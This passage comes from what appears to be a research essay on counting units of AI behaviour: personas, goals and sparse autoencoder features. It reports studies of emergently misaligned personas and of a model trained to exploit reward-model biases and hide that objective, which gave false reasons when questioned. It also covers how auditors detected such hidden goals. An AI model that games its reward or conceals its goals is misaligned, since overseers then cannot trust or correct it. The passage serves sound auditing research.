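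A persona can persist without a sharp boundary. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in a model's position on the assistant axis. They conclude that the position depends more on that message than on where the model was before, which we would not expect of a deep basin. To count basins, researchers would have to start a model from many points between the proposed regions and see whether it moves into one of those regions.

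The remaining rule groups responses into one persona if they vary together across situations. This rule is closest to the reason for counting personas, but its results can depend on which responses researchers compare. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet in ten attempts at each test question, these last three gave at least one harmful reply to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively.

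Harmful replies and an admission of misalignment therefore go together after some kinds of training but not others. The term "evil persona" could also cover the versions that deny being misaligned, since a villain might well lie about being one, but then knowing that a model has an evil persona doesn't predict whether it will admit or deny misalignment.

### Traits from what agents do

Researchers can also look for responses that vary together across models instead of within one. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, follow a long tradition in psychology of inferring people's traits from what they do repeatedly and the words they use. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task.

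They measured 318 features of each record. Of these, 211 describe actions, such as how often an agent plans or whether it checks its work after editing a file. To obtain them, a language model labelled each step using the ten actions of the Act-ONOMY catalogue and their sub-actions. The other 107 describe language, such as the share of negations or positive words. After adjusting for the task and for the software that connects a model to its tools, Zhao and colleagues applied three filters:

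| A feature had to | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Give similar averages in random halves of a model's runs on one task | Reliability of 0.7 | 179 |
| Rank models similarly on different tasks | Average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| Differ between models more than chance variation between runs would suggest | 10% of the variance between models | 79 |

Factor analysis then identified six underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations among the 79 features. "Planful" and "deliberate" come from actions, and "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist" come from language. A planful agent, for example, states its next move at almost every step. An energetic one narrates its checking with phrases such as "let me check".

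These six are dimensions rather than characters, so every model has a score on each, and two models can differ slightly on all of them. The names are also broader than what was measured. "Responsible" largely reflects words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", which an agent could use while deleting a customer's files. Zhao and colleagues analysed actions and language separately, so a joint analysis might have found a different number of factors.

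Asking the models about themselves would have given different results. The six scores had an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 with the models' answers to a human personality questionnaire. Even the "energetic" score and self-reported extraversion, which ought to match, had a correlation of only 0.07.

### How much does a persona predict?

The two action factors explain 78% of the variance in their features, and the four language factors explain 71%. These percentages describe only differences between models' averages, on features that had already passed the filters. Of the 179 features that were stable within a task, 61 (about a third) failed the test across tasks and were too specific to the situation to count as traits. Even for a feature that passed every filter, up to 90% of the remaining variance could be between runs of the same model. Knowing which model is running may therefore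 not help much in predicting what it will do in a particular run.

Lu and colleagues' results show a similar gap. A handful of components explain 70% of the differences between roles' average activations, but each average covers the same questions, which removes most of the effect of the question. In 18,777 ordinary chat replies, persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects what the reply is about and how the model phrases it. A small change in activations can turn a refusal into compliance, so these percentages don't measure how much of the model's behaviour a persona determines.

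A more direct test is whether a model's position on the assistant axis in one reply predicts harm in the next. The correlation with the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance. The axis leaves out a lot about a character. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A description of the whole persona would probably predict harm better than this single number.

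Further training can also make personas less reliable guides to a model's behaviour. Costa and Vicente had four models play 100 personas and asked each persona 30 questions about morality, ten times each. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before further training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on insecure code also made answers under the same persona less repeatable in all four models. Costa and Vicente conclude that this training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, in addition to any change in which character it plays.

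### A natural unit or a loose label?

The best reason to treat the persona as a natural unit is that a single change, such as steering with the toxic latent or further training, can shift many responses towards or away from misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it briefly on correct health advice. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.5%, although the new examples had nothing to do with code. This would be hard to explain if each harmful response were a separate behaviour. But the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code, so that tendency did not disappear along with the persona.

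Li and colleagues argue that "evil persona" is only a loose label. They measured how close each test prompt was to the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The closer the prompt, the more evil the fine-tuned model's reply, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, so the link for single prompts is probably weaker. They argue that if a model had simply become evil, its replies would not depend so much on the prompt. When they told four models to act evil instead of training them on harmful data, the average correlation was only −0.08.

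That average hides large differences. The correlation under the evil prompt was +0.69 for Gemma but −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as for Olmo after harmful training. A persona could also be real but active mainly in situations that resemble its training, just as a person may be cruel only at work.

The test of whether directions transfer is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both copies had acquired the same persona in the same direction, removing either direction should have lowered the rate. At least in Olmo, "evil" appears to cover more than one internal change.

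The persona is a useful unit for predicting what else may change when training alters one response, but the evidence doesn't provide a list of personas that researchers could use as a denominator. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour personas explain, and they give an example where the count is ambiguous even in principle. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate Alice, who knows what happened and lies. Or it might simulate an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The replies could be identical, but researchers would count one dishonest persona in the first case and two honest ones in the second.

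## Goals

Someone who counts behaviours by goal would group actions that promote the same outcome, even if they look nothing alike. A dishonest Alice might give a false date, change the subject or hide a file, all to keep the user from learning something. An ignorant Bob might give the same reply as Alice about the Olympics, but he wouldn't be trying to keep the user from learning anything.

As a unit for counting behaviours, a goal is an outcome that a model's actions promote and that helps explain why the model takes them. The second condition is needed because every action also has effects that are not goals. One test is to change which actions promote the outcome and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. If a model hides a file to keep the user from learning what it says, it should stop once the user has read it, whereas a model that hides files out of habit would go on hiding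 it.

### An audit of a hidden goal

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked others to find it. The goal concerned reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. They trained Haiku on documents that described all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five for testing.

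Haiku went on to exploit biases it had never practised exploiting. Anthropic argues that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that they all earn high scores, so the model must be exploiting the biases to score highly. If it had only picked up 47 separate habits, the other five should not have appeared. The researchers also trained Haiku never to admit why it behaved this way.

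Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of the teams could also examine a sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended work, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviours to errors in reward models and list all 52. The three teams with the data succeeded and the fourth failed.

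The successful teams found the documents about reward models and could then read the list there or ask the model what it knew about such biases, so they did not have to observe 52 habits one at a time. This gave them a list of what the model had learned about reward models, but an auditor would still have to test whether the model acts on each entry. Anthropic also warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

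### One goal or 52 biases

Because the teams had to supply both the cause and the full list, their graders never had to choose a unit. An auditor who supplied only one of the two would get very different scores depending on that choice:

| What the auditor reports | Coverage if the unit is a goal | Coverage if the unit is a bias |
|---|---|---|
| The objective, but no particular bias | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 of 52 (0%) |
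| Ten biases, but not the objective | 0 of 1 (0%) | 10 of 52 (19%) |

Only the first auditor could predict that the model will use more bullet points if it learns that reward models like them, and only the second could predict that it will put chocolate in an omelette. Predicting particular actions from a goal also requires knowing the model's beliefs about how to achieve it. A list of goals is shorter than a list of habits partly because it leaves those beliefs out.

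A later experiment came close to the second row of the table. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, then gave this replica a small set of extra weights, trained to make models describe what they have learned from fine-tuning. In reply to 100 general questions, the replica admitted to 16 of the 52 biases (31%), up from two before, but it never stated its goal of scoring highly with reward models.

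The training of the extra weights may explain this. The researchers trained them to report one behaviour per model, using descriptions such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead", which identify a habit but not its purpose.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested another method on the same replica and counted replies. They trained a second "honest persona" to review each reply after the model had written it. The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the replies that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of those that did not. Like any usage-weighted coverage, the 96.6% figure gives little information about rare biases.

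If a model has only one goal to find, a single audit finds either all of its goals or none. On a strict count of goals, an auditing agent that listed forty biases but missed the purpose behind them would score the same as one that found nothing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents attempting the Haiku challenge uncovered the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and the success rate rose to 42% when another program combined the findings of many agents.

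### How many actions?

Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about people. In Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), somebody flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson holds that this person does "not do four things, but only one", which we can describe in four ways. Elizabeth Anscombe had taken the same view of a man who moves his arms, operates a pump and so poisons the people in a house. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she said that counting these as different actions is like counting the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as two men.

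In *Action and Crime* (1994), Alvin Goldman starts from the principle that if two things are really one, they share all their properties. He imagines that Ned plays the piano, which sends Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing causes Molly to wake, but his putting Dolly to sleep does not. Goldman concludes that Ned performs several different actions, whose relation we express with "by", as in "Ned wakes Molly by playing the piano."

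Critics object that this view counts too many actions. If John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, he has kissed her once, not three times. Goldman answers that the kissing, the kissing tenderly and the kissing on the cheek are instances of three different types, so there was still only one kiss. The one-action view also has odd results. The man at the pump moved his hands before he poisoned anybody, but if the two are the same action, he moved his hands before he moved his hands. Philosophers have proposed answers to both difficulties, and intermediate views, but have not settled the matter.

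This dispute is about single occurrences. Both sides agree that flipping a switch and alerting a prowler are different types of action, so Davidson's view does not reduce four entries in an inventory to one. The dispute does affect how many entries each case falls under. Suppose a model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, and by doing so raises its score, misleads the user and spoils a breakfast. For Davidson, this is one case that falls under four entries. The entries then overlap, so researchers have to pick one entry per case before they can add up shares. For Goldman, there are four cases with one entry each. The entries don't overlap, but the number of cases depends on how many descriptions the researchers supply.

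Suppose 20 of 100 recipes contain out-of-place chocolate. On Davidson's view, a method that finds only those recipes has a usage-weighted coverage of 20%. If researchers describe each chocolate recipe in four ways and every other recipe in one, there are 160 cases on Goldman's view, 80 of them involving chocolate, and coverage rises to 50%. Davidson's way of counting is safer for measuring coverage, because the number of recipes doesn't depend on how many ways researchers describe them.

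Anscombe also proposed a way to tell which description gives the goal. If someone asks the man why he is moving his arms, he will say he is pumping water, and if they ask why he is doing that, he will say he is poisoning the people in the house. He will not mention frightening a squirrel, even if his movements also do that. But her method relies on what the agent would reply, and a model may have learned to hide its reasons. For example, when someone asked Haiku why it had put chocolate in a recipe, it answered that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

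### Many goals fit the same behaviour

If auditors can't trust a model's answers, they have to infer its goal from what it does. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model seeks its users' approval or a high score from a reward model, and has tested three of these four requests:

| Request | Recipe the user would like best | Recipe the reward model would score highest | Model's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
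| Cake | With chocolate | With chocolate | With chocolate |
| Biscuits | With chocolate | With chocolate | With chocolate |
| Ice cream | With chocolate | With chocolate | With chocolate |
| Omelette | Without chocolate | With chocolate | Not tested |

Both goals fit the three results, and only the omelette case could distinguish them. Suppose the auditor now tests that case and the model's recipe includes chocolate. This counts against approval-seeking only if the model can accurately predict what users like. A model that sought approval but wrongly predicted that everyone would enjoy chocolate with eggs would write the same recipe.

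Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They write about inferring people's preferences, but the argument applies to other agents too. An agent's policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number, and so represents what the agent values. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. An explanation of the policy is a pair (p, R) that fits it:

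p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof is short: let the planner produce π whatever the reward function is. Three kinds of explanation are therefore always available:

- The agent values nothing, so R is zero everywhere, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent values exactly what it does. R is 1 for the action that π takes in each situation and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
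- The agent values the opposite of what it does, and its planner always picks the worst action.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, does not rule out these three contrived ones. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these three add very little to that minimum. A realistic account of somebody's goals and biases would be longer, and reversing both its reward function and its planner would produce a rival of about the same length with the opposite goal. Program length depends on the programming language, so the result applies to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

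Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already discussed in 2000 how an agent's behaviour can fit more than one reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which action is best. Researchers can resolve other ambiguities, such as the one between approval and score, if they can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different situations. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe may remain, because the observer does not know what mistakes the agent makes.

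People often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they could not have derived from observation alone. Auditors can also make assumptions about models, for example that a model is reasonably competent, but the goals they count will then depend on those assumptions.

The number of goals is as uncertain as their content. Haiku's behaviour on the 47 trained biases fits a single goal, getting a high score from reward models, together with beliefs about 47 ways to do so. It also fits 47 separate goals, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and no beliefs about reward models. Haiku's behaviour on the held-out biases is evidence for the single goal, because a model with that goal would be expected to exploit them too.

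Even knowing the reward function may not settle the number. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their replica to prefer replies with a high reward over replies with a low one, and calculated the reward like this:

reward = number of biases that were relevant to the exchange and that the reply exploited

The training objective is a single total with a term for each bias. A model that had learned it perfectly might have one goal, to raise the total, or 46 goals, one for each bias used in this training. It would write the same replies to the training prompts either way.

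The replica exploited the held-out biases more after this training, which again favours a single goal. A second test gave less clear results. The researchers showed the model news articles, one of which revealed a preference, such as for bullet points, and checked whether the model followed that preference more often when it was a reward model's than when it was someone else's, such as an academic reviewer's. In Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the replica, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The replica may have learned to do whatever the planted documents describe, without a general aim of pleasing reward models. It may also have taken on the persona of an AI with those habits.

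### Means and ends

Anscombe's man poisons the people in the house because he believes that killing them will bring world peace. Each answer to "why?" gives a goal, and all but the last are also means to a further one. The size of an inventory therefore depends on which links in the chain it includes. Suppose a model has one final goal, three subgoals that serve it, and four kinds of action for each subgoal. An auditor has found one subgoal and its four kinds of action:

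| What the inventory includes | Entries | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The final goal only | 1 | 0 (0%) |
| The final goal and subgoals | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| All goals and kinds of action | 16 | 5 (31%) |

It can also be hard to tell a means from an end. One of the biases in the planted documents is that reward models give very low scores to replies that admit to the effects of flawed training. Hiding the objective is therefore both a means to a high score and one of the listed biases. But the researchers also trained both models directly to hide it, so concealment may have become a goal of its own or a habit. To find out, an auditor could convince the model that reward models now give high scores to candid replies. If the model hid its objective only to get a high score, it should start to disclose it.

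Finding a subgoal may reveal little about the final goal. A model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is to sell them something both have reason to win their trust. If an auditor lists "seeks the user's trust" as one behaviour, both models have it, although a developer would want to change only one of them.

A list of subgoals can also grow without adding any information about the model. In an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Thompson considers someone who intentionally pushes a stone from one point to another. That person also intentionally pushes it half the way, a quarter of the way and so on, and there is no smallest action. Similarly, an agent that sets out to write a 64-line program also sets out to write the first 32 lines, the first 16 and the first eight. The division has to stop at single tokens, but an inventory of subgoals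 would become useless long before that.

### Looking for goals inside the model

Since the same behaviour can fit many goals, researchers may hope to find the right one in the model's activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise a common way of doing this, in which researchers list the features that a belief, desire or intention should have, look for an internal state with those features, and conclude that the model has that mental state.

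Friedman and Duede argue that such a match often fails to rule out other interpretations. For example, people can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. Observers can tell the two apart only by varying the practical stakes, which may change what people accept but should not change what they believe. Intentions raise a similar problem. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on one rhyme word while an alternative still influences the line. One philosopher took this to show that the model lacks the commitment an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind, and that it affects how they carry out their main plan.

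Friedman and Duede recommend starting with a model's behaviour in many contexts. Researchers can vary its training, its prompts, the tools available to it and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. The tests should also be severe, meaning that the model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis about it were false. Asking Haiku for a cake recipe is not a severe test of whether it seeks a high score, because any model might suggest chocolate. Telling it about a new bias is a much more severe test, since a model with a fixed set of habits would have no reason to act on it. Friedman and Duede accept that a finding in one context may not hold in another, so auditors who follow their approach can attribute a goal to a model only within the contexts they have tested.

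The best reply starts from the result about planners, that even a complete record of what a model does in every situation leaves its goal open. More observation therefore can't be enough without further assumptions. Friedman and Duede themselves quote the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, who point out that behavioural evidence about language models is limited but we have "perfect internal access" to them. Internal evidence could show whether a model's beliefs about reward models help produce its recipes, which the recipes alone can't show.

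The Haiku audit provides some evidence of this kind. While the model was writing a recipe with out-of-place chocolate, its active features included some about cooking and others about reward-model biases. Searching the training data for text similar to the recipe would find only more recipes. The researchers then switched the reward-model features on and off, and found that they helped to cause the chocolate. That would be surprising if the model simply had a habit of adding chocolate. To learn this, the researchers still had to observe behaviour, namely how the recipe changed.

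Researchers with access to a model's activations may still not know what they represent. In the replica, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model quoted countries' populations, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also on the documents that described these biases. This suggests that the different actions have a common cause, as they should if they serve one goal. But in the original Llama, before anyone had planted the goal, the same feature was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. The common cause could be an aim to score highly, or only a memory of the documents. Researchers could distinguish these by convincing the replica that reward models no longer score film recommendations highly, and checking whether it stops making them.

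## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons inconvenient units to list. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's activations that are easier to interpret. Many hoped that these directions would be the model's real features, which anyone could then list and count.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

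At a chosen layer, the model's activations for one token form a long list of numbers, x. The encoder turns x into a second list, f, with one number for each latent:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

Here W₁ is a table of learned weights, b₁ is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative numbers, and often small positive ones, to zero. Most of f is therefore zero. A latent is active on a token if its number is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

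x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using latents, such as the sum of their strengths, and researchers choose its weight, λ. A common variant, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each token.

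Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary has latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild (3, 4) exactly from the first two latents, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, it is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the single latent.

Researchers choose the number of latents, which is the number of columns in W₂, before training. The number of latents in OpenAI's autoencoder, 2.1 million, is therefore not a measurement of GPT-4o.

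One might hope that the right size would show up in the results. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Four of them give the pattern:

| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
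| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error was still falling at the largest size. The number of unused latents doesn't indicate the right size either, because many training methods deliberately reactivate inactive latents. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with five methods, and with four of them fewer than 1% of latents never activated.

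Researchers often choose the dictionary size by rules of thumb, although description length could offer a more principled method. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to find where two language models perform differently, reports that changing the dictionary size or making sparsity stricter had no consistent effect on the number and types of features.

### Splitting and stitching

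Researchers at Anthropic described feature splitting in 2023. One of their smaller dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. An inventory of features would then have three entries instead of one for the same model.

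Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones. If so, every large dictionary would be a refinement of a smaller one, and researchers could convert a count from one to the other. They define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its members divides into smaller parts.

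To test completeness, the researchers used a method they call stitching, which adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates something already there, and the researchers can replace its counterparts with it. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

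By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the dictionary of 768. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than at other times for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 higher for the larger one, so the smaller dictionary did not capture something about the phrase. At each of the four steps in dictionary size from 768 to 12,288 latents, adding the novel latents improved reconstruction on average.

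Anthropic found concepts missing from its 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. A larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. An auditor who interpreted every latent in the smaller dictionary would have reached 100% count coverage without an entry for those elements.

### Three colours and three shapes

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they combine features instead of dividing them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with just one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary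 because fewer latents are active at once, which is also why it favoured the single latent for (3, 4).

Suppose an auditor has found everything to do with blue:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 2 | 1 (17%) |
| Every combination | 9 | 1 | 3 (33%) |

If the nine combinations are equally common, blue inputs are a third of all cases under either dictionary. But the six latents don't form a partition, because every input activates two of them. The list of nine also isn't a refinement of the list of six, because "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square".

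Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations of this kind by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E.

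Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts therefore carry information about the whole latent. But the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The researchers also chose the number of meta-latents, 2,304, so there is no more reason to treat the meta-latents as the final units than there was to treat the latents that way.

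Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist. They tested two fairly small models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

### Latents with exceptions

Even a latent with an obvious meaning may not cover all the cases its name suggests. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a latent in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. When they set latents to zero one at a time, the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. This effect disappeared if they first removed the part of the latent's direction that stood for "starts with S", so the "short"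 latent had absorbed the "starts with S" feature for that word.

Absorption reduces the number of active latents when one feature occurs only alongside another. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, a general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. With a separate latent for each, the average number of active latents per input would be 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the general latent is inactive whenever the specific one is active, the average is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the reconstruction is just as good. The autoencoder learned the second arrangement. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

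A latent labelled "flattery" could mislead an auditor in the same way. If a latent for nursing had absorbed the compliments to nurses, the flattery latent would be inactive on them. The auditor would not notice the gap by reading the texts that activate the flattery latent, since those would all be flattery.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such gaps by having a language model read texts that activated a latent and write ten new ones like them. They then measured the latent's sensitivity, which is the share of the new texts that also activated it. They tested 1,347 easily interpreted latents from a dictionary of about a million, and 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts. Poor texts probably didn't cause these failures, because people judged 79% of the texts that did not activate their latent to be indistinguishable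 from the originals, close to the 83% for genuine examples. The 6% may not hold for the whole dictionary, because the researchers' filters had excluded about four fifths of its latents. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so a longer list of features tends to have less reliable entries.

### Different seeds, different latents

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting dictionaries. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other to maximize the average similarity, first using the encoder weights and then using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at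 least 0.7.

For Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. By this rule, two such Llama dictionaries together contain roughly 223,000 different latents, so training a second one would add 70% to the list.

Many of the latents that don't recur are easy to interpret, which makes them hard to dismiss as noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the others.

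Smaller dictionaries match each other more closely. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% between five dictionaries trained with different seeds. Each had only 15 latents, which described whole sentences, and a dictionary that small is reproducible because it is very coarse.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how likely each latent was to have a close match in another run. The average probability was about 75%. Roughly half the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off at around 8%.

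The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Individual latents differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. Similarly, two maps can describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east, and neither pair is the correct one. Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that autoencoders can differ in the same way. When 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane, the latents that represented them recurred only about a quarter of the time, while latents for features not confined in this way almost always recurred.

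They also pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. The new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. This method is good for making the list more reproducible, but the researchers again set its length at 16,384. Which latents count as stable also depends on the similarity threshold, since a stricter threshold leaves fewer matches.

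### Training methods that reduce splitting

Several newer training methods try to stop general features from losing cases to more specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one that trains nested dictionaries together. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must each larger group that contains them. A general latent such as "punctuation mark" then has to cover commas too, because the smallest dictionary has no room for a separate comma latent. In a simulation, this avoided the absorption that an ordinary autoencoder showed. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested design doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run.

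C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty for spreading one feature over several latents. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 on four tokens. The usual penalty adds up the strengths, so it is 4 whether one latent represents the feature on all four tokens or two latents represent it on two tokens each. C²R instead squares each latent's strengths, sums the squares over a batch of tokens, takes the square root, and adds the results. This gives √4 = 2 for one latent and √2 + √2, or about 2.83, for two. The method applies this penalty to each latent and the one most similar to it in direction, and the penalty shrinks to zero as the directions approach a right angle. This should leave unrelated features unaffected, though it may merge distinct features that have similar directions.

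Over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, C²R lowered the average absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.07. The average number of latents per first letter fell from 1.10 to 1.04, or from about 28.5 to 27 latents across all 26 letters, but the confidence intervals overlap. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, C²R did not change the number of latents per letter. Matryoshka training reduced absorption further, to 0.04, but with slightly worse reconstruction.

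Neither method yields a stable count. Jin and colleagues fixed the dictionary at 65,536 latents in every run, so less splitting makes room for other latents without changing the total. They used the five runs to check whether the scores were repeatable, rather than whether the same latents reappeared. They also had to choose the new penalty's weight. Doubling it reduced absorption further but began to harm reconstruction.

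### The case for atomic features

A more ambitious reply is that natural units exist and researchers have misread the instability. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its activations by adding up features from a fixed set of M, using at most K at a time. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this set is the only efficient one. No other set can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input, and a smaller set must sometimes use at least twice as many per input.

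This seems to conflict with the colours and shapes example, where a dictionary of nine latents used one latent per input instead of two. The cases differ because "varied enough" requires the strengths of features to vary independently. A single latent for "blue square" works only if blueness and squareness always occur in the same proportion. If their strengths vary independently, one direction can't reproduce every blue square, and the dictionary needs separate latents for colour and shape. Whether a model's features vary this freely is an empirical question.

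Peng and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common features, and larger ones add rarer features. To test this, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary.

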